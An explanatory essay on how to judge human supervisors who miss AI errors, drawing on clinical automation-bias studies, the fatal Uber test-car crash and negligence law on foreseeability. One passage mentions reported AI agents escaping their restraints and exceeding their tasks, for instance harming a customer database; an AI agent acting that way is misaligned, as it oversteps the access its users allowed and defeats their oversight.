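Small differences in what the screen shows can reverse the result. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians abandoned the right answer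 in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one citation supported the assistant's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

A physician misled by a convincing citation therefore did what most peers did, while one who accepted the AI's answer without any apparent support did not. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. Still, an assessor applying the substitution test needs to know exactly what was on the screen, which a log that records only "AI recommendation accepted" does not show.

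Making the same error as the AI also doesn't prove that a person relied on it, because some cases mislead both doctors and AI systems. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw a wrong AI suggestion in 51 consultations and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). In another 47 consultations, the AI's suggestion was wrong but hidden from the physicians, who still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

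At the other extreme, pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) rarely adopted the AI's errors. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Across studies, the share of people who go along with an AI's error ranges from about a tenth to about four fifths, depending on the task, so the research doesn't support a general rule that anyone would have missed the error.

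### When most peers would fail

A radiologist who followed a wrong suggestion in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did what most of their peers did. Reason's tree would normally classify this as a blameless error, which is fair to the radiologist. But the hospital has also learned that its safeguard fails more often than it works, and the tree doesn't address this. The next radiologist can miss a cancer under the same conditions and also pass the substitution test.

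The hospital assigned the radiologist to catch the AI's errors. If most competent people cannot do this, a finding that the radiologist was no worse than average should worry the hospital more than a finding of negligence, because the hospital cannot fix the problem by retraining or replacing one person. Htin makes a similar legal argument in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

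The NHS's *Being fair tool* handles this better than Reason's tree because it sends managers back to the system review. For AI supervisors, that review should end with the employer either changing the task until most competent people can do it or no longer counting the supervisor as a safeguard. Otherwise the employer can clear one person after another of blame while still telling patients, regulators and insurers that a human checks every result.

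Relying on what peers do also has the opposite weakness. If half the night shift watches films while monitoring a system, a supervisor who does the same can point to plenty of peers. This excuse differs from the radiologist's because the radiologist's peers tried to do the job and failed, while these peers did not try.

### Who counts as a peer

The substitution test needs a group of peers, which an airline pilot's licence and flying hours help to define. Many people who supervise AI systems have jobs that did not exist a few years ago, with no licence, no agreed training and no record of how often competent people fail at them. The assessor therefore has to choose the comparison group, and that choice can determine the outcome of the case.

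Seniority matters in several studies, but its effect varies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training in breast imaging had a much larger protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the study included only 20 residents.

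In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, reliance on the AI did not fall steadily with experience. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis in 66% of cases, junior residents in 80% and senior residents in 84%. Accepting it was usually wise, since the final diagnosis was correct in 96% of those cases. A senior resident who accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI would look ordinary compared with other residents, but less so compared with professors.

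Profession and task also matter. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, found that they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgment. A hospital that asks a nurse to check an AI's reading of a skin lesion should therefore not judge the nurse by how a dermatologist would have performed.

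The substitution test places the imaginary peer in the same circumstances, including the tool's failure to flag the cancer. The fair comparison is therefore with someone who had the same training, saw the same prompts and was just as far into the shift. Critics after an accident tend to picture an unaided expert who sees the tumour on the scan. That comparison leaves out the tool's effect. A radiologist in the Nottingham study who missed a cancer with the tool would probably have caught it unaided.

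An employer can find such people. It can show an old failure to other supervisors, mixed in with routine work so that they don't know which case matters, and count how many catch it. Asking colleagues in a meeting whether they would have noticed the failure gives much weaker evidence, because they already know what it was.

### "Would", "could" and "should"

Reason's "could" and Johnston's "would" versions of the substitution test both concern what people actually do, but the trials show that they can give opposite results. In the lung study, a few pathologists adopted wrong AI output and nearly all the others avoided it, so a pathologist who adopts it passes the "could" version but fails the "would" version. The "could" version is too easy to pass for AI supervision, because some competent person could also have missed almost any failure that a supervisor misses.

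A "should" standard judges a person by what they ought to have done, even if most peers do less. Critics often apply this standard after a crash. When Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in a Tesla Model X in March 2018, Tesla said the accident could have happened only if Huang had not been paying attention. Even if this is true, Tesla was comparing Huang with a driver who never stops paying attention, and such drivers are rare.

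It is fair to expect of people only what they can do. No one can stay vigilant for a whole shift just by deciding to, but a supervisor can decide to leave their phone in a locker, take the breaks on offer, and form their own view of a scan before opening the AI's result if the system allows it. An assessor can hold people to these choices whatever their colleagues do. Whether someone should have noticed a failure is better judged by how peers perform under the same conditions. Using both standards lets the tired radiologist pass without also excusing the people who watched films on the night shift.

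### Two hundred failures a year

Suppose an AI system fails 200 times a year and its supervisor catches 95% of the failures. On average, the supervisor will miss 10 a year. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance of catching all 200 is 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%.

| Share of failures caught | Average misses in 200 failures | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | more than 99.99% |
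| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |

A supervisor who catches 95% of failures has a better than even chance of missing at least one in 14. Even someone who catches 99% will probably miss at least one in a year. These estimates assume that misses are independent, which is a simplification. If misses cluster on bad days, more supervisors will get through a year without a miss, but the average number of misses will still be 10.

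The result of the substitution test therefore depends on whether the assessor asks about one failure or a whole year. A peer probably would not have missed this particular failure, because peers catch 95% of them, but would almost certainly have missed at least one during the year. If the assessor asks only about the particular failure, every miss counts as below standard, even when the supervisor is performing exactly to standard. In a team of 20 such supervisors, this would produce about 200 failed tests a year.

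It is better to compare the supervisor's miss rate with that of their peers, but luck alone makes these rates vary widely. About 97% of supervisors with a true catch rate of 95% will miss between 4 and 16 failures out of 200. An employer might praise the one who missed 4 and send the one who missed 16 for counselling, although they are equally good at the job. If the assessor answers Reason's question about past unsafe acts by counting misses, without considering how many failures each person faced, they will mostly pick out whoever supervised the most.

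A supervisor who misses a normal number of failures may still be culpable for one of them. One of the ten may have happened because the supervisor was asleep or on the phone, so the assessor still has to ask about the circumstances of the miss that caused harm.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

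The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve and enters a straight section | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds off braking | Looking down |
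| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Alert already sounded | Starts to steer |

The system never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the danger was a false alarm. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash altogether.

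The system had therefore left Vasquez to handle the emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Herzberg was in clear view, and the street lighting was sufficient.

Vasquez had looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. The camera had recorded her placing a phone in the bottom of the console, and records from a streaming service showed her account playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The phone's screen was out of the camera's view, but the NTSB concluded from her gaze and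 these records together that she was watching it.

Uber had removed much of what might have made up for an inattentive operator. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In the simulations, its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

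Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, according to Fortune (2019), while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars and that a new tablet let one person do both jobs. Vasquez had not used the tablet since the start of the final stretch of automated driving, so an excessive workload does not explain why she looked away, even though Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when tasks compete. A colleague in the passenger seat might still have noticed Herzberg, or told Vasquez to put the phone away.

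The company banned phone use and had a camera in every car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An NTSB finding of probable cause does not assign legal fault or blame.

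In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal* article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. If she completes it, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour. She had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

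Vasquez fails the substitution test when compared with an attentive operator, who would probably have stopped in time or at least slowed down. Whether a *typical* Uber operator would have been attentive is harder to establish. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. That is a small number, since Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. But managers usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported an infraction, so many more operators may have used their phones undetected. Uber could have learned how its operators normally behaved by sampling the video.

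Even if phone use turned out to be common, that would not clear Vasquez under the standard suggested above. She could have put her phone away, Uber treated phone use while driving as grounds for dismissal, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching video. Widespread phone use would be strong evidence against Uber's management and a reason to treat Vasquez less severely than someone whose conduct shocked their colleagues.

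### A wandering mind and a chosen distraction

Htin argues that the streaming "illustrates the 'vigilance decrement' in action", because a brain with nothing to do looks for stimulation. The NTSB makes a similar point when it calls prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also describes Vasquez's 26.5-second gaze as deliberate.

The timing counts against Htin's reading. The show started playing at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Vasquez had barely begun monitoring on that trip, so the monitoring cannot have worn down her attention and led her to turn to the show. The vigilance decrement also concerns people who fail to detect something while they are watching, and someone looking at a phone has stopped watching.

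Complacency is a better explanation. After 73 trips on the same route, Vasquez may well have come to believe that the car could manage without her. That would help explain why the choice seemed safe, and it makes her conduct seem less callous. But complacency doesn't make the choice an involuntary lapse. A roofer who stops wearing a harness after years without a fall is also complacent, but still chooses to work without it.

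Htin's other example is closer to an involuntary lapse. When the autothrottle of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned in 2021, the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes, and the aircraft crashed. Htin writes that the system's reliability had lulled them, and does not suggest that they chose to do something else.

Suppose Vasquez had left her phone at home and kept her eyes on the road, but been thinking about dinner when Herzberg appeared. The outcome might have been the same, but the case against her would be much weaker. People do not usually decide to let their minds wander, and they often notice only afterwards. An assessor should treat this as human error, ask how long the supervisor had been watching, and change the work.

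This distinction is harder to apply in practice because a chosen distraction often leaves traces, such as phone records or a downward gaze on video, while a wandering mind leaves few, since the person seems to be looking in the right direction. Investigators may therefore find it easier to prove that someone was distracted than to show that someone was trying and failed. If the records show that the supervisor's eyes were open and no phone was in use, the assessor should not assume some undiscovered carelessness.

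Many cases lie between the two. A supervisor starts the shift attentively, sees nothing go wrong for two hours, and then picks up a phone. Picking it up is a choice, but the monotony made it much more likely. This supervisor deserves less blame than someone who arrived planning to watch a film, and the employer deserves more, particularly if it offered no breaks and no other way to stay alert.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

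Vasquez could not have prevented the crash 1.2 seconds before the impact, but most people do not think her culpability depends only on what she could do at that moment. They likewise blame a drunk driver who reacts too slowly to brake in time, because the driver could have chosen not to drink or not to drive. In what philosophers call tracing, a person's blame for a later failure comes from an earlier choice that led to it.

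Culpability tests already trace some errors to an earlier choice. Reason's questions about unauthorised substances and knowing violations both concern such a choice, even when the error that followed was a slip. It is hard to know how far back to go, because nearly every lapse has some earlier choice behind it, even if only the choice to take the job.

Tracing seems fair under three conditions. The person must have had real control over the earlier choice. They must have been able to see at the time that it could lead to this kind of failure. And the choice must have made a difference to what happened later.

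Vasquez meets the first two fairly clearly. Nothing in the NTSB's report suggests that anyone pressured her to use the phone. Her training had included scenarios with jaywalking pedestrians, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered them. She did not need to know how the software classified objects to see that she might miss someone in the road while looking down.

The third condition is more debatable, because the NTSB concluded only that an *attentive* operator would probably have had time to react. Even without the phone, Vasquez's mind might have wandered after nineteen minutes of uneventful automated driving. But she spent five of the last six seconds looking down, and she would have had some chance of noticing a pedestrian if her eyes had been on the road. The phone very probably reduced Herzberg's chances of survival, though nobody can say by how much.

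A wandering mind usually doesn't meet the first condition. Sometimes it results from an earlier choice that an assessor can reasonably judge, such as staying up all night for pleasure before a shift or muting the alerts because they are annoying. If the supervisor was tired because the employer had scheduled a double shift, the choice was mainly the employer's. Agreeing to do a monotonous job is too remote from the lapse to make it culpable. If it were enough, every lapse would be culpable and nothing would count as human error.

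Tracing also makes the punishment depend less on luck. Any of the operators Uber caught using phones might have been looking away when a pedestrian crossed, and nine of them kept their jobs. If the culpable act is choosing to use a phone while supervising the car, Vasquez's choice was about as bad as theirs, although its consequences were far worse.

The same reasoning applies to managers, who often make their choices even earlier and with more time to think. Uber, for example, cut the crew to one without the pressure of an emergency on the road. By February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, but it kept sending operators out alone.

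## Whether the AI's failure was foreseeable

Rafaela Vasquez could have known that watching a phone was dangerous without understanding Uber's software. Many supervisors are instead accused of looking at what the AI produced, seeing nothing wrong and letting it through. Whether they deserve blame depends partly on whether they could have foreseen the failure, and the answer changes with how precisely the assessor describes that failure.

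### Three levels of foresight

Suppose a nurse's job is to approve a medical chatbot's recommendations. The chatbot suggests a standard dose of a drug for a patient whose failing kidneys clear it slowly. The nurse approves the dose, and it harms the patient. Calling the chatbot's failure foreseeable could mean any of three things.

| Level | What the nurse knew or could have known | Where an assessor would look |
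|---|---|---|
| General | The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes | Nowhere, since everyone on the ward knows this |
| Type | The chatbot tends to overlook kidney function | Training records, bulletins, earlier incidents |
| Case | This dose was wrong for this patient | What the screen showed, and what nurses learn about the drug |

If it is enough to know that the AI can make mistakes, every nurse on the ward foresaw the error, and the question doesn't distinguish between them. If the nurse must have known about that type of failure, the verdict depends mostly on what the hospital had told them. If the nurse must have been able to recognise the specific error, the verdict depends on what the screen showed and on ordinary nursing knowledge.

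A nurse can know that the chatbot often fails to account for kidney function and still miss a particular wrong dose, for example because the screen did not show the kidney result. A nurse who sees the result and knows the drug can also spot the wrong dose without having heard of the chatbot's failing.

How specifically a failure must have been foreseeable depends on the accusation. General knowledge that the car could fail was enough to condemn Vasquez's phone use, because that risk was why someone was in the seat. General knowledge is also enough to expect a hospital to test a chatbot before putting it on a ward. But a supervisor who was paying attention and approved a bad recommendation could have acted on general knowledge only by distrusting every recommendation. To blame that supervisor, the assessor should have to show that the supervisor knew about the type of failure or could have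 recognised it in this case.

### What the tests and the courts require

Under the airline version of the foresight test, an average operator might not see approving a chatbot's dose as risky. If the nurse and the chatbot together make fewer errors than the nurse alone, using the chatbot lowers the risk, even though some errors remain. The nurse is much more culpable if they knew that the chatbot mishandled kidney patients but they did not look at the kidney result.

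Recklessness in Marx's sense demands more, and a vague awareness that software makes mistakes doesn't amount to conscious disregard of a serious risk.

Negligence law also covers risks that a person should have seen but did not. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that US courts may examine foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was closely enough linked to the injury. A nurse's duty is rarely in dispute, because nurses owe patients a duty of care whether or not a chatbot is involved.

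At the breach stage, the jury considers what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, how likely and how severe the harm was, and what precautions were available. It must judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two equally drunk friends drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers.

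The link between breach and injury also depends on a fairly general description of the harm. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of negligence law, as Steenson (2023) describes it, the test is whether the harm was of the same general type as the harm that made the conduct wrongful.

An overdose is exactly the type of harm that wrong dosing advice causes, which seems to count against the nurse. But the nurse breached a duty only if a reasonable nurse would have taken some precaution, such as looking up the kidney result before approving this drug. In the drunk driver's case, anyone could see at the time that the driver could take a taxi. Whether it was reasonable to expect a precaution from the nurse depends on what the nurse knew about the chatbot, the drug and the patient.

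*Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, quotes the torts scholar Clarence Morris's observation that courts call an accident unforeseeable when they describe it in detail and foreseeable when they describe it generally. The same AI failure could be described generally as "the chatbot suggested a wrong dose" or in detail as "the chatbot missed a kidney result that the laboratory had filed under an unusual heading." According to the article, courts deal with this problem by developing conventions for describing recurring kinds of case. Hospital managers have no such conventions for AI failures, so they should at least write down what level of detail they are using, and why, before they reach a verdict.

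### Selbst's argument

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst made the fullest case that users often cannot foresee AI errors. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, concentrates on tools that advise a human decision-maker. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can breach a duty of care only if some level of care would have prevented the harm.
2. Developers often design these tools to find patterns that people cannot find.
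3. The user of such a tool therefore often cannot tell, at the time, whether a particular output is wrong.
4. If it was reasonable to use the tool at all, it cannot be unreasonable to miss an error that no human could detect.

In practice, users cannot foresee an AI system's particular errors. Courts must then hold users liable either for every error, which is no longer negligence law, or for none of the undetectable ones. Selbst expects courts to avoid the first option.

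Selbst bases the premise about patterns on a contrast between self-driving cars and a security tool that learns what normal traffic on a company's network looks like. A car's vision system is built to do what people already do, so anyone watching can see that it has mistaken a bus for something else. If intruders were already in the network when the security tool learned, it will treat their activity as normal, and the technician overseeing it has no independent picture of normal traffic to check it against.

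The support for the third premise comes from medicine. When a tool recommends a treatment tailored to one patient and the patient gets worse, nobody can go back and try the alternative. A wrong diagnosis is usually discovered, but often only through the harm it causes, which is too late to help the doctor who had to decide whether to believe it.

Selbst worries that injured people will go uncompensated, not that doctors will be treated unfairly. Someone applying a culpability test can accept much of the argument without sharing this worry, because a hospital can clear a nurse and still choose to compensate the patient.

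Selbst also acknowledges limits to the argument. With single-purpose tools, the kind of harm, the risk and the likely victims are foreseeable in the ordinary legal sense. Selbst calls individual errors a new kind of unforeseeable harm because users cannot act on what they can foresee. Users also remain responsible for obvious errors. For example, a drone pilot should ignore an AI's instruction to fly out of the permitted area for no sensible reason.

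Some errors become obvious once the tool shows how it reached its answer. One model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because asthma patients noticed breathing problems early and received urgent treatment. A doctor who could see that the model counted asthma as protective would know to overrule it. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor would not have known whether to believe it.

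The third premise is too broad, because it does not hold for many of the people who now supervise AI. Specialists in two studies could often recognise an error. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers working unaided could see most of the cancers that the tool failed to mark, and the pathologists in the 2026 lung trial rarely adopted the model's errors.

However, when the Nottingham readers used the tool's prompts, they missed many cancers that they had the knowledge to see. Selbst's argument does not cover these errors because they were detectable, so a reader who made them has to rely on the substitution test.

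### Warnings, error rates and incidents as replies

Several lawyers think existing law can handle unpredictable AI. Lior argues in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) that tort doctrines are flexible enough, and the retired judge Brian MacKenzie takes a similar view in *AI Tort Liability* (2025). Herbosch accepts in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that neither developers nor the organisations deploying AI can entirely foresee what it does. According to Abungu, Herbosch argues that liability is still possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm.

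If general knowledge that an AI can fail is enough to make its failure foreseeable, and the chatbot's screen warns that it can make mistakes, the nurse could hardly call a mistake unforeseeable. This argument works well against a developer, who can respond to general knowledge by testing for longer, adding alarms or delaying the release. Abungu's proposal to relax foreseeability in favour of injured people is similarly aimed at developers, because they chose designs that perform well but are hard to understand or predict. The nurse did not choose the design, and the warning applies equally to every dose, so it does not help the nurse identify the rare harmful one.

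Published error rates are more informative, but an overall rate also doesn't identify which predictions need a second look. The lung pathology model was wrong in about 1 in 44 observations. A pathologist who knew only this and rejected a prediction at random would reject a correct one about 98% of the time. The rate can help a hospital decide whether to use the model and how much checking to pay for.

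Error rates for particular kinds of case can show a supervisor when a failure is more likely. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 come from patients with metal implants. It gets 1% of the ordinary scans wrong and 20% of the implant scans. The overall error rate is 2.9%, but 20 of the 29 errors are in the implant scans, which make up a tenth of the total. Knowing the separate rates gives a radiologist a reason to slow down when an implant appears, which knowing only the overall rate does not.

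The strongest objection to Selbst's argument, which Selbst largely accepts, is that cataloguing the cases AI systems get wrong may reveal patterns in errors that seem mysterious. Selbst cites a study of a sepsis detection tool at Duke University's hospitals, where clinicians developed new expertise and intuitions about the tool as they used it over time. Once colleagues generally know when to doubt a tool, a person who never doubts it is easier to fault.

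AI agents weaken Selbst's assumption that the kind of harm stays predictable. Selbst wrote in 2020 about single-purpose tools and thought that more versatile systems might bring unexpected kinds of harm. Abungu lists products that now carry out long tasks across many applications, including a 2026 Claude Code feature that coordinates several agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that an agent may cause harm in a way that its user did not fully choose and its developer did not specifically foresee.

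Selbst also anticipated the paradox that knowing a system might do almost anything could widen what counts as foreseeable. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas describes a year of headlines about agents escaping their restraints. After those headlines, an engineer cannot credibly say that nobody imagined an agent exceeding its task. It would be fair to tell an engineer who gave an agent unrestricted access to a customer database that the failure was foreseeable, but that criticism is much weaker against one who restricted the agent sensibly and missed a harmful command in a long log.

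### Controllers without training in machine learning

Selbst bases the argument on what users can know. Marc Baumgartner and Stathis Malakis reach a similar conclusion for air traffic controllers, based on what employers have taught them. The EU definition of just culture protects conduct "commensurate with" a person's experience and training. Baumgartner and Malakis wrote in 2023 that controllers receive no formal training in machine learning, in methods such as neural networks or in their limitations. If something goes wrong while controllers are using an AI assistant, they can argue that their conduct was perfectly commensurate with their training. It is then hard to blame them, and the burden moves to the employer to provide enough suitable training.

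They add that the assistant's opacity seems to be the organisation's responsibility too, and that the concern extends to engineers, testers and safety staff. They also say that older automation follows fixed rules, whereas machine learning systems can change their behaviour as they receive new data. A controller's long experience with conventional equipment may therefore help less than it appears to.

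The argument is strong when the accusation depends on knowledge that only the employer could have supplied. If an assistant performs badly when the military closes part of the airspace, and nobody told the controllers about this weakness, the employer cannot reasonably expect them to have known about it. Reason's tree would also class the error as system-induced.

But controllers have extensive training in keeping aircraft apart. If an AI assistant proposes something they should recognize as dangerous from that training, not understanding neural networks doesn't excuse them for accepting it. The phrase in the regulation refers to all of a person's training and experience, not just to a course on the equipment that failed.

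The argument could also be used against the staff it protects. If a lack of training excuses controllers, an employer might run a short course, record who attended, and blame them for every later error. The 2025 trial in Pakistan shows why that would be unfair, since flawed AI advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate it critically.

What a training course covers matters more than whether the controller took one. Baumgartner and Malakis ask whether controllers should learn about topics such as overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely and handles new data badly. A controller can understand overfitting without knowing which of the system's suggestions it has affected. Htin proposes that employers use simulations to train people on how the system fails, and compares this with US railway rules that require training on the limitations of automated train control. A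 controller who has practised with the assistant's known failures has a basis for recognising them. An employer that argues a failure was foreseeable because of training should have to show that the training covered that type of failure.

### The controller's peculiar suggestion

Baumgartner and Malakis imagine a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion from a neural network assistant, and they ask who is to blame if something goes wrong. They leave the question open. The answer depends on what made the suggestion peculiar.

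Suppose the assistant proposes a climb that would take one aircraft through the level of another nearby. The controller can see both aircraft on the display, and avoiding such conflicts is the core of the job, so recognising the error requires no training in machine learning. The controller's culpability still depends on workload, the time available and what peers would have done, but the controller cannot say that the failure was unforeseeable.

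Now suppose the assistant proposes an odd detour that creates no visible conflict. The controller passes it on, and the aircraft flies into severe turbulence because the assistant was using old weather data. The route's oddness was weak evidence of error, because people use such systems to find solutions they would not find themselves. Selbst recalls the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, when one expert thought the program's 37th move must be a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. If the controller had no sign that the weather data was old, Baumgartner and Malakis are right, and the organisation is responsible for the failure.

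The verdict changes again if a bulletin the week before had warned controllers that the assistant sometimes used old weather data when suggesting detours. The suggestion looks no stranger than before, but the controller now knows the type of failure and which suggestions it affects. If there was time to check the current weather, an assessor can reasonably ask why the controller did not.

The suggestion may not have seemed odd to anyone until after the incident. An investigator who knows about the turbulence may describe an ordinary-looking detour as odd. The assessor should look for signs that the controller had doubts at the time, such as a query to a colleague or a long pause before accepting, and show the suggestion to other controllers without telling them what happened.

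### When experience with the system misleads

Most supervisors learn what to expect from an AI system by working with it. That experience is useful, but AI systems are often much better at some cases than at others, and the cases they handle badly need not be the ones people find hard. Selbst gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is more accurate than doctors overall but improves diagnosis much less for women than for men. If the manufacturer tested only overall accuracy, the doctor cannot know about the gap.

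Long experience with an AI system can hide a high error rate on unusual cases. A supervisor who has seen 500 outputs without an error can be about 95% confident that the error rate for that mix of cases is below 0.6%. If only 10 of the 500 were of some unusual kind, the same calculation allows an error rate of up to about 26% for that kind. Both figures hold only if the supervisor would have learned of any errors, which is often not the case. A radiologist may not hear for years about a cancer that both they and the tool missed.

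A supervisor who trusts an AI system in an unusual case because of its good record in ordinary ones has made an understandable mistake. Most people would have to be told that the record does not carry over, and usually only the vendor or the employer has enough data to tell them.

Updates create a similar problem. Selbst warned that developers may design AI systems to change with new data and adapt to each site, unlike machines that stay the same after leaving the factory. Even when a model changes only with a new release, the supervisor's experience is with the old version. Abungu adds that abilities can appear suddenly in larger models instead of improving gradually, which is another reason not to assume that the next version will behave like the last.

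An update can mislead people even when it improves the system. Suppose nurses have learned that a chatbot suggests doses that are too high for elderly patients, and they routinely reduce them. The developer fixes the problem, but nobody tells the nurses. They keep reducing doses that are now correct, and some patients receive too little of the drug. The nurses relied on the same kind of expertise that the Duke clinicians developed, but the update had made it wrong.

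Someone usually knows that the system has changed. Htin points to US Food and Drug Administration guidance under which a manufacturer describes in advance what it plans to change in a device, how it will validate the changes and what risks they could bring. The plan might cover retraining a model on new patient data or extending it to new groups of patients. A hospital could use such a plan to write a short notice for each release, listing the cases to watch more closely. If the hospital had this information and did not pass it on, it should not fault a nurse for trusting past experience. The same is true if it announced only "performance improvements", because that gives the nurse no reason to do anything differently.

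The assessor needs to know which version of the AI system was running, when it changed and what the supervisor had heard about the change. Neither Selbst nor Abungu measures how often updates mislead supervisors, so the assessor should look for evidence that the change mattered in this case rather than assume it did.

### When a failure becomes a known one

The English Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), where two patients had become permanently paralysed after receiving a contaminated anaesthetic. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of the drug in sterilising fluid, which was normal practice, and the fluid had seeped in through cracks too small to see. According to e-lawresources' summary of the case, the court found no breach of duty because nobody knew at the time that contamination could happen this way. Lord Denning warned in a passage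 quoted by Alexi that "it is easy to be wise after the event", though he later took a much harder line in *Alidair*.

The ruling protected the hospital from blame for a risk that nobody had discovered. A hospital that kept storing ampoules the same way after learning about the cracks would not have had that defence.

Htin suggests that AI failures once considered unforeseeable could likewise come to count as foreseeable. Organisations would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and a risk would count as known once it had appeared there often enough. Other developers would then have a duty to protect against it, even if they had not read the database.

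That standard is reasonable for a company with staff to read incident reports, but it would be harsh on a nurse at the end of a night shift. The developer, the hospital and the nurse can learn of the same failure months apart, and each should answer for what they did after they knew or should have known about it. After US investigators reported that Tesla's Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, Tesla could not treat the next such failure as a surprise. A driver who had never seen the report, and whose car gave no specific warning, might still have been surprised.

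Before a warning counts against a supervisor, it should meet four conditions:

- It reached the supervisor in a form they could reasonably be expected to read and remember.
- It described the type of failure closely enough for them to recognise a case of it.
- It applied to the version they were using and to their kind of work.
- It told them something they could do, such as checking the kidney result before approving certain drugs.

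"AI can make mistakes" fails at least two of these. A notice that the chatbot overlooks kidney function when it suggests doses of a named drug could meet all four. One clear notice like this may be enough to make the failure foreseeable to a supervisor who has read it, without a string of incidents. Some outputs are so plainly wrong that a supervisor needs no warning about the AI. Selbst cites a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price under which no standard of care would ever permit a doctor to follow a recommendation to give a pregnant patient thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects.

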